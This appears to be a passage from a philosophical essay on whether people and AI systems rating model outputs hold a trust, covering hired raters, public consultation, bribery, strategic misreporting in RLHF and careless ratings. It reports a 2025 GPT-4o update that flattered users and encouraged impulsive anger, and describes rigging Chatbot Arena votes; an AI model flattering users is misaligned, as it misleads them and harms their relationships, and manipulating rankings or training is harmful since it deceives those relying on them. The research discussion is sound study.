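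The comparison with voting is closer when officials use a model to make decisions. Suppose a county uses one to sort applications for housing aid. An applicant can't take her application to a different model, and she has to accept the result. A person who rated the model's treatment of such applications would have a small part in something very like government.

### Hired raters

Hired raters often have considerable discretion, because developers commonly ask them which output is better and give them limited instructions. Buyl and colleagues compare this with the discretion of judges, who must also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. But judges usually give reasons, and higher courts can correct their mistakes before many other cases follow them. A rater's choice between two medical answers doesn't show whether she cared about accuracy, a calm tone or length. Once the company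 releases the model, that choice can affect millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues conclude that raters have too much discretion and that developers examine it too little.

Judges get their power from a public authority for public purposes, while a hired rater gets hers from a company, which can tell her what to value, discard her answers and stop giving her work. In the extension role, she only helps the designers do what they would have done themselves.

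The rater doesn't represent the public either. According to Lodoen and Orchard, Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers, while Anthropic's were largely white. This would matter a great deal if a company claimed that its raters could decide on behalf of everyone who uses the model, but not much if it wanted people who could apply its policy accurately.

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has authority just because she is a rater, since none of the usual sources of authority seem to apply. The people affected haven't consented to her decisions or elected her. He thinks raters could gain authority as a group if the developer chose them at random or made the group representative, and agreed to let them decide.

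It seems to follow that a hired rater is usually not a trustee for the public, though she can still have serious duties. She is more like a clerk whom the aunt employs to compare investment funds for the boy's money. The clerk is not the boy's trustee, but he has a duty to compare the funds honestly. If he took a broker's bribe to recommend a bad one, he would wrong the aunt and help to wrong the boy.

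These duties depend on the rater's role. A rater who applies the company's judgment should follow its policy even where she would have chosen differently, unless it requires her to do something wrong. The pharmacist should say which dosage is correct, even if the company won't like her answer. Neither has to decide what would be best for the public, which is the main thing Mill asked of voters.

### Users who click approval

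Ordinary users also rate AI outputs, by clicking an approval button or choosing between two answers. Lodoen and Orchard show ChatGPT asking a user which of two responses she prefers, and presume that OpenAI will use her choice to train a future reward model. The user may not know this, and may think she is adjusting her own account or being polite.

Whether she has any power over others depends on what the company does with her click. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies explain this to users. Its checklist covers whether users know if their feedback will change future answers for everyone or only for them, who will see it, and which parts of the conversation the company will collect. The paper treats these as matters of good design, but they also matter morally, because a woman who thinks she is choosing only for herself has no reason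 to consider anyone else.

Suppose a user asks an AI about a proposed tax and clicks to approve the answer because it agrees with her party. If her click affects only her own account, she may be making herself less well informed, but she doesn't affect her neighbours. If the company trains the public model on her click, she helps bias the answers they get. But the company asked her only whether she liked the answer, and she told the truth, so it would be unfair to accuse her of betraying a trust that nobody told her about.

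The company is better placed to prevent the problem because it decides which private reactions become rules for everyone. It can, for example, separate complaints about errors from matters of taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that tags users' comments as relevant if they concern factual errors, flawed logic, safety or missing information. It tags requests to shorten an answer or change its tone as irrelevant, because they reflect one person's preferences or situation. Human checkers then review the tags.

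This is close to Mill's distinction, since it keeps choices of the club kind from counting as judgments about what everyone should get. But political feedback will often be hard to sort. A user who complains that an answer about the tax is one-sided may be pointing out missing information or may only want the answer to favour her side. Whoever decides how to classify her complaint has more power over other users than she does.

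A user could hold something closer to a trust if a company told her plainly that her choice would affect everyone and asked her to judge what would be good for them. She could then accept or decline the task. But she would be one volunteer among many, and people who volunteer to rate political answers are unlikely to be typical of the public.

### Members of the public consulted on a model's rules

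A developer can also consult the public about the rules its models should follow. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, gave their reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer.

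OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

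OpenAI introduced the study by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. By Coyne's criteria, though, the participants supplied evidence about what people prefer and did not have the authority of a mini-legislature, because the study meets neither of Coyne's conditions for authority. The participants were diverse but, as OpenAI acknowledged, not a representative sample of the world's population, and the company never agreed to be bound by what they wanted. It also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules.

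OpenAI asked participants to rank the answers by their own preferences, which also fits the evidence role. A voter who chose this way would neglect what Mill thought she owed the public, but a survey of preferences needs participants to answer this way. A participant's duty is therefore to report her preferences honestly. If she instead guessed what would be best for everyone, OpenAI would learn less about what people like her want.

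But honest preferences don't settle what the rules should be. OpenAI noted that participants judged individual answers without necessarily considering wider effects, such as the use of its models for targeted political persuasion at scale. A participant might reasonably want a chatbot to write forceful messages for her favourite candidate, but she might feel differently if she had to decide whether every campaign in the country should be able to send voters a million such messages. Someone has to consider those wider effects, and in this study OpenAI's reviewers did.

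*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in this study rated and wrote. About 17 people contributed to the criteria for each prompt, so each person had a much larger share in the result than a voter has in an election. For a prompt on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, several criteria were that the model should give arguments on both sides, and one was that it should take seriously the possibility that people would work less. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and warned that it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

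They say the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and describe the collection mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They also used language models, with some human review, to help remove unclear criteria and write the shorter version. This is a reasonable way to edit a survey. If the participants had been legislators, leaving out a minority's proposals because they conflicted with more popular ones would have required a rule the participants could accept.

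OpenAI's staff still make the final decisions about its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from many departments approve the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes. But it didn't check its final proposals with the participants in the 2025 study, and it admitted that a process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

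A public body can have influence without making the final decision, particularly if it chooses the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts for the 2025 study and acknowledged that they shaped the feedback. In an earlier exercise with OpenAI, 1,000 American participants helped set the agenda for an online forum, according to a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government site. That gave them somewhat more control, but not a vote on the rules.

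Public consultation therefore creates a weaker duty than a vote does. Suppose a county surveys residents before deciding whether to close a bus route, and a man who never takes the bus says he rides it every day. He has misled the county, and his false answer could hurt his neighbours. But the commissioners hold the power to close the route, and they can't excuse a bad decision by blaming the survey.

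### AI systems that rate other AI outputs

Language models now do some of the rating. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train language models, reports that developers increasingly rely on data that other models generate. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model takes the place of the person who compares the answers. Coyne notes that this is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found the results as good or better.

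In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to possible answers. Coyne thinks this combines two of the roles he distinguishes. The designers extend their own judgment by choosing fairly specific principles. The model also provides a kind of evidence about what a word such as "harmful" means, because it draws on how people used the word in the text it learned from. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, so the model extends that group's judgment rather than the company's.

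Written principles still leave many choices unsettled. Buyl and colleagues point out that Anthropic described a process in which the model draws one principle at a time and uses it to compare two answers. In the case of the tired woman, a principle about sending people to experts would favour one answer and a principle about reducing anxiety the other, and the list doesn't rank them. Buyl and colleagues also found large discrepancies between human preferences and the choices of three models then in use, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

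An AI rater therefore has something like power and discretion, since it can affect many people in cases where its instructions don't determine an answer. But a trustee must also be able to owe loyalty and answer for a breach. A court can order the aunt to repay the boy, or it can replace her. A company can retrain or replace an AI rater, but that wouldn't hold anyone responsible for what went wrong. If the aunt let a computer program choose the boy's investments, his complaint would be against her for relying on it, and perhaps against the people who made it.

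This conclusion holds however good the program is. An accurate AI rater might serve users better than a tired human one, just as a good program might invest better than the aunt. But the developer would still be responsible for choosing the rater, writing or adopting its principles, and checking what it did. If a representative group had the authority to choose the principles and did so, its members would share the responsibility.

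The study behind OpenAI's public consultation shows why checking AI raters matters. OpenAI had an AI model rank answers by its rules, the Model Spec, and used the rankings to find where the public disagreed with those rules. The model had earlier learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Using a different model could also change the rankings, and therefore which disagreements OpenAI's reviewers saw.

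### Whether the trust rests on the rater or the developer

Lange gives the best reasons for thinking the developer is the trustee, or at least a fiduciary. His argument concerns AI assistants that people use for a long time, such as tutors, advisers and companions. Developers have continuing discretion over how these assistants affect people's mental health, decisions and attention. Users can't inspect the training or easily protect themselves, and they come to rely on the developer as they share more of their lives with the assistant.

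Lange doesn't think that discretion over someone's important interests is enough to create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have it over their employees without being their fiduciaries. There must also be an express or implied undertaking to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on it. He finds an implied undertaking in the design of the assistants, since a companion that shows constant concern for a user encourages her to believe that it is there for her sake. Some companies also make express commitments. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. By Lange's standard, this looks like part of an undertaking.

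A hired rater makes no such undertaking to users, who don't know who she is and can't rely on her, so she would not be their fiduciary on Lange's account. She would hold a trust on Mill's broad premise that power over others is enough to create one. Lange's example of the employer is some evidence against that premise, as the example of company shares was.

But requiring an undertaking would also weaken the original argument about votes, because voters don't promise their fellow citizens anything when they register. A defender of Mill would have to say, with Palmerston, that the law entrusted the vote to them for everyone's good, and that this takes the place of a promise. Raters usually lack this too, because no law or public body has given them power on behalf of the people their ratings will affect.

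Lange allows that developers may share control with others, and says that whoever has control then has the duties too. In most cases, the developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions, decides how to combine their answers and can ignore the result. A rater who gave thousands of judgments that nobody checked might seem to have some control over the model, but the developer's failure to check them doesn't pass its duty on to the rater. Similarly, the aunt would still be a trustee if she let a clerk run the boy's account and never looked at the statements.

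Saying that raters hold the trust also risks shifting blame onto them. Coyne worries that a company could present raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping most of the control, and so appear to have handed over responsibility for harm it could have prevented. He calls this "responsibility laundering." A worker who spent an afternoon comparing medical answers shouldn't have to take the blame for a company's decision to release a chatbot that discourages people from seeing doctors.

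Lange's duties also resemble the aunt's in that a developer can breach them without harming anyone. Suppose a company trains its companion app to make lonely people talk longer because it earns more when they do. The company would have a conflict of loyalty even if a particular user enjoyed every conversation, just as the aunt would if she kept the broker's 500 dollars.

The trust Lange describes is narrower than Mill's because the developer owes it to individual users. Suppose a campaign worker asks a chatbot for a thousand messages, each designed to play on the fears of a different voter. The messages might serve her well, but the voters who receive them may never have used the chatbot. A developer loyal only to its users would have no reason to consider those voters. Any duty it has to them must come from somewhere else, such as Mill's premise about power or an ordinary duty not to harm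 people.

On political questions, a developer's good intentions toward everyone may not be enough. Coyne thinks that leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism, so he wants representative raters to have authority over those decisions. He considers the objection that raters can't have authority over the company that set up the process, and replies that a company could set up an independent body and then leave it alone, as governments do with independent agencies.

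Suppose an AI company drew 200 people by lot, asked them to decide how its model should handle disputed elections, and committed in advance to follow the majority. It would tell them to consider everyone the answers might affect, including people who never use the model. These raters would hold something very close to a juror's trust, because they would have discretion and a share in a real decision, which the company had entrusted to them to make for the good of everyone affected. The company would still keep part of the responsibility, because it would have chosen the question and could decide never to ask them another.

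## Paid, strategic and careless feedback on AI systems

Suppose an AI company chooses 200 people by lot to decide how its model should handle disputed elections, and a candidate's campaign offers one of them 500 dollars to vote for the answer it prefers. She takes the money and votes that way. If anyone who gives feedback to an AI system can breach a trust, she has, because she let the campaign answer a question that the company had left to her judgment.

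Most raters have no such authority, so most bad feedback isn't a breach of trust, but it can still be wrong. A hired rater who takes the campaign's money cheats her employer, and one who clicks at random takes wages for work she hasn't done.

### Wages and bribes

Paying people to rate AI answers is no more suspicious than paying jurors, as long as the pay doesn't depend on what they decide. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked possible answers from a chatbot. They were told to rely solely on their own opinions. A labelling company paid them between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on their country and education but not on which answers they preferred.

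Some payments depend on the answer without being bribes. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged whether certain choices in an economic game were socially appropriate. They could earn a 40 pence bonus by picking the most common answer to one randomly chosen scenario. The researchers wanted accurate answers and had no stake in which answer was most common.

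But the bonus does change what a participant has reason to say. If she thinks a choice is acceptable but expects most people to condemn it, she earns more by condemning it. That incentive suits a study of social norms, which is about what most people think. The same bonus would be a bad way to pay the panel of 200, because each member would have a reason to guess the majority's view when the company had asked for her own.

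Whether a payment is corrupt can therefore depend on the rater's role. Suppose the company offers a bonus to raters who agree with its designers. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes, the bonus rewards good work. If the company offered the same bonus to the panel, it would be buying a decision it had promised to leave to them.

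Taking money from an outsider with a stake in the verdict is much harder to defend in any role. A pharmacist who rates medical answers may sincerely think one drug is best. If its manufacturer secretly pays her to prefer answers that recommend it, the company that hired her can no longer tell whether her ratings reflect her judgment of the drug or the influence of the payment. Telling the company about the payment would help, since it could discard her ratings or seek a second opinion. But even with the company's consent, it wouldn't be fair to let the manufacturer buy the advice patients receive.

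### Ratings that please the rater

A rater can also favour herself without taking money from anyone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined being the person most human judges had thought was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took that person's side or didn't. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

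People who got the flattering answers were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live conversations, they were about 10 percent less willing to make repairs than the other group. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the answers about 9 percent higher. In the version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments and 2,405 people, a single flattering conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

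These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Still, they show how an honest rating can harm someone who took no part in it. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister may truthfully report that she liked the answer that took her side. If a company trains its model on many such reports, the model may take users' sides more often, and those users may be slower to apologise to the people they have quarrelled with.

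Something similar probably happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the clicks had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

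Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of the company's tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update appeared to like it. OpenAI released it because of those positive signals, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

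Nobody could fairly blame the users who clicked approval, and OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its assessment an early one. But even if the clicks contributed little, only the company could have seen what they would do in combination.

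### Exaggerating to get one's way

A strategic rater misreports her view to move the result toward what she wants. Suppose three raters are asked how cautious a chatbot should be about home remedies, from 0 (it recommends anything) to 100 (it always sends people to a doctor). They want 40, 50 and 60, and the company takes the mean. If all three report honestly, the result is 50. If the third rater reports 90 instead, the mean rises to 60, which is what she wants.

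| What the raters report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 50 and 60 (all honest) | 50 | 50 |
| 40, 50 and 90 (the third exaggerates) | 60 | 50 |
| 0, 50 and 100 (the first and third both exaggerate) | 50 | 50 |
| 40, 60 and 60 (someone bribes the second) | 53.3 | 60 |

The first rater loses by staying honest, since the result is now 20 points from her own view instead of 10. If she responded by reporting 0 and the third rater went up to 100, the mean would return to 50, and neither could push it any further. But the company would think its raters were deeply divided, when their real views were only 20 points apart.

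Using the median, the middle report, removes the temptation. The third rater can report any number above 50 and the median will stay at 50. If she reports a number below 50, the median falls, the opposite of what she wants. As long as each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number, none can gain by lying.

Using the median to guard against exaggeration also limits the influence of sincere extreme ratings. Suppose the third rater is a doctor who sincerely thinks the right number is 90 because she has treated people poisoned by home remedies. The mean of the honest ratings is 60, but the median is still 50, so a company that uses the median learns little from her alarm.

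The median does not protect the result against bribery either. A herbal medicine company that wanted a less cautious chatbot would gain nothing by paying the first rater to report 0, but if it paid the second rater to report 40, the median would fall to 40. The median makes honesty the best policy for raters who care only about the result, and a bribed rater also cares about the money.

### What resistance to strategy costs

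Training a language model is harder to protect from misreporting than choosing one number, because answers differ in many ways at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. They prove that two recently proposed methods for training models on raters' preferences (RLHF) are not strategyproof.

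One of their proofs uses an example with two raters and two possible answers. Say the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, and Answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The training method favours whichever answer has the higher total value to the raters.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
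| Value to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater claims if she pretends to hate warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A wins. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, B wins. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5, so together they are worse off. With more raters, the damage can be far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost as bad as possible.

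They also prove that complete protection can greatly reduce the model's benefit to raters. For any strategyproof method with *k* raters, there are cases where the trained model gives them at most 1/*k* of the total benefit that the best model would give. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The proof relies on a theorem about elections by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. In the form used here, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The other nine raters may want the opposite of what that one rater wants, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

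Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming, roughly, that a developer can adjust each quality of the model independently, for instance making it briefer without making it colder. Their method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much she cares about each quality, then takes the median across raters for each quality separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the model that would do best if the errors in them were unfavorable.

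This method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many halves the limit on her gain. The method also loses some accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on the possible error. Part of it shrinks as the number of raters grows, because the median of a large group tends to be close to its mean. Another part grows with the number of raters unless each of them makes more comparisons. If the company doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing, or eight times as many in total.

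These theorems describe worst cases and don't measure how often raters lie. To manipulate a real model, a rater would need to know a lot about the training method and the other raters, and most hired raters have little reason to try. The danger seems greater when people volunteer to rate political answers, because some of them will care a lot about the result.

The theorems also use "honest" in a narrow sense. A rater is honest if she reports what she wants, even if she wants something unfair. So a strategyproof method could stop a member of the panel of 200 from exaggerating her support for an answer that helps her party, but it couldn't make her consider whether the answer was good for anyone else.

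### Votes on public leaderboards

Ratings can also mislead people who are choosing between models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models from these votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily someone could manipulate the ranking. To avoid corrupting the real results, the researchers ran a simulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes, less than 0.06 percent of the votes in the simulation, could raise a model's rank. They also tried several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

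The study shows that such manipulation is possible, not that any company has done it. It still weakens the excuse that one person's votes are too few to matter. A visitor who votes honestly has almost no effect on the ranking, but a small organised group can change it a lot, partly because most other visitors aren't trying to help any particular model.

A dishonest vote on a leaderboard is wrong mainly because it is a lie. Voters are asked which answer is better, and people rely on the ranking to choose a model. A developer's employee who votes for her own company's model because she thinks its answer is better isn't lying, but she has a conflict of interest that the public can't see. A hospital comparing chatbots would want to know about that conflict.

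### Careless and inconsistent ratings

Trust law treats carelessness and disloyalty as different wrongs. An aunt who is trustee of her nephew's fund but never reads its statements fails him even if she takes nothing for herself. Raters can be careless in the same way, but inconsistent ratings are poor evidence of carelessness.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and some scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's two scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater probably had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and had made one up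 on the spot in 14. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how 100 people rated pairs of similar requests. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another version of it.

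These inconsistencies don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of the requests. A company that trained a model on the original verdicts could therefore get a more permissive model than if it had removed those raters first. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better model.

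It would be unfair to call all these raters negligent. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and neither their politics nor their personalities explained much of it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. A person who can't tell that a recorded choice isn't hers can hardly guarantee that her choices reflect settled opinions. The study also found that reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the usual quality measures, so a company might not notice either.

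Extra pay may not improve feedback much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested, and offering some of them payments for being among the best performers made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more, since people who viewed it favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected.

A rater's duty of care is therefore modest. She should read the answers, apply the instructions and avoid inventing an opinion when she can say that she has none. But if the company makes her choose between two answers, she cannot report that she has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people may answer "I don't know."

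Whether the company should remove inconsistent raters also depends on the raters' role. If it wants evidence about which requests are dangerous, it may reasonably give less weight to someone who scores the same request both 100 and 0. But if it has promised a representative panel the final decision, removing members for inconsistency is like making voters pass an exam. Removing them would also skew the result, since the remaining members would tend to be stricter.

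### Asking what would be good for everyone

If raters hold a trust, a company might tell them to judge on the public's behalf rather than their own. Coyne gives the example of asking raters, as representatives of their community, how much weight helpfulness and harmfulness should get. The evidence that such instructions change people's answers is limited.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people in an online survey to choose between two lists of principles for an AI system. The researchers had derived one list only from raters' choices between answers. For the other, they also used the reasons raters gave and people's general statements about how AI should behave. Participants first said which list they personally preferred, then which they preferred for governing AI for the US population.

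The totals hardly changed. The second list won by 41 to 10 as a personal choice and by 40 to 10, with one tie, as a choice for the country. But people's explanations changed somewhat. Seven people mentioned fairness when explaining their personal choice, and 13 did when explaining their choice for the country. Mentions of the model's tone fell from nine to five.

This is a weak test of whether people vote differently when they think about the public. The same people answered both questions in the same order, and some may have wanted to seem consistent. More importantly, neither list clearly benefited participants at other people's expense, so they had little to give up by choosing for everyone. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one question or the other and ask about cases where the two answers would probably differ, such as whether a chatbot should write persuasive messages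 for the rater's own party.

An older study did create such a conflict. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five experiments based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Foley also recommends to voters. Participants played a game in which four players harvested trees, some from much better positions than others. Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, either to help the worst-off players or to harvest as many trees as possible by helping those already doing well. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others didn't.

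In four of the five experiments, people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. Their odds of choosing it were 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew. The effect wasn't clear in the other experiment, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B." In the second experiment, the researchers later moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept the same principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it.

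Weidinger and colleagues withheld the information people would have needed to favour themselves, rather than telling them to be impartial. So the experiments support hiding a rater's position from her more than instructing her to ignore it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* also draws on Rawls, and on psychological research on deliberate ignorance, to look for ways to keep bias out of decisions. The AI company could apply the idea by removing the candidates' names and parties from the examples it shows the panel. But a member who has followed the election might still recognise the candidates, and no one can hide from a rater whether she is old, religious or unemployed.

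### When design can replace a duty

Bentham's view of votes as reports of each person's interest also fits feedback on AI systems. A company that wants to know how its model serves different people should want raters to answer according to their own interests. For example, a blind man who uses a screen reader knows that a long table takes him ten minutes to get through. If he rated the table by guessing what most users would like, he might approve it, and the company would lose information that it couldn't easily get from anyone else.

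The company still has to decide what to do with such reports. Suppose the table saves 90 sighted users one minute each but makes ten blind users spend ten more minutes each. The sighted users would win a simple vote by 90 to 10, although the table wastes ten minutes overall. If the company adds up the minutes people report instead, it reaches a better decision but gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. It could reduce that problem by timing people as they read, since a measurement is harder to fake than a complaint. It could also produce two versions of the answer, so that neither group would impose its format on the other.

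In cases like this, good design can largely replace the rater's duty to the public. The rater only has to be honest about herself, and the company can often ensure that she gains nothing by lying. It can also ask the same question twice to find careless answers, or prevent approval clicks on one person's conversation from changing everyone else's model. These arrangements shift the duty to consider other people to the company, which chooses the questions, the averaging rule and which raters to exclude.

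The panel of 200 is different, because its members must judge what is fair to people whose interests they don't share. A secret vote would still help, because a campaign that paid a member couldn't check how she voted. Secrecy would also make it harder for the company to spot careless members, unless it kept a coded record of the votes that members couldn't show to anyone. Even then, a member could take the 500 dollars and vote as she promised, or vote for whatever hurts the party she dislikes. The record would look the same as if she had thought hard about what was fair, so the company would have to rely on her to do that.
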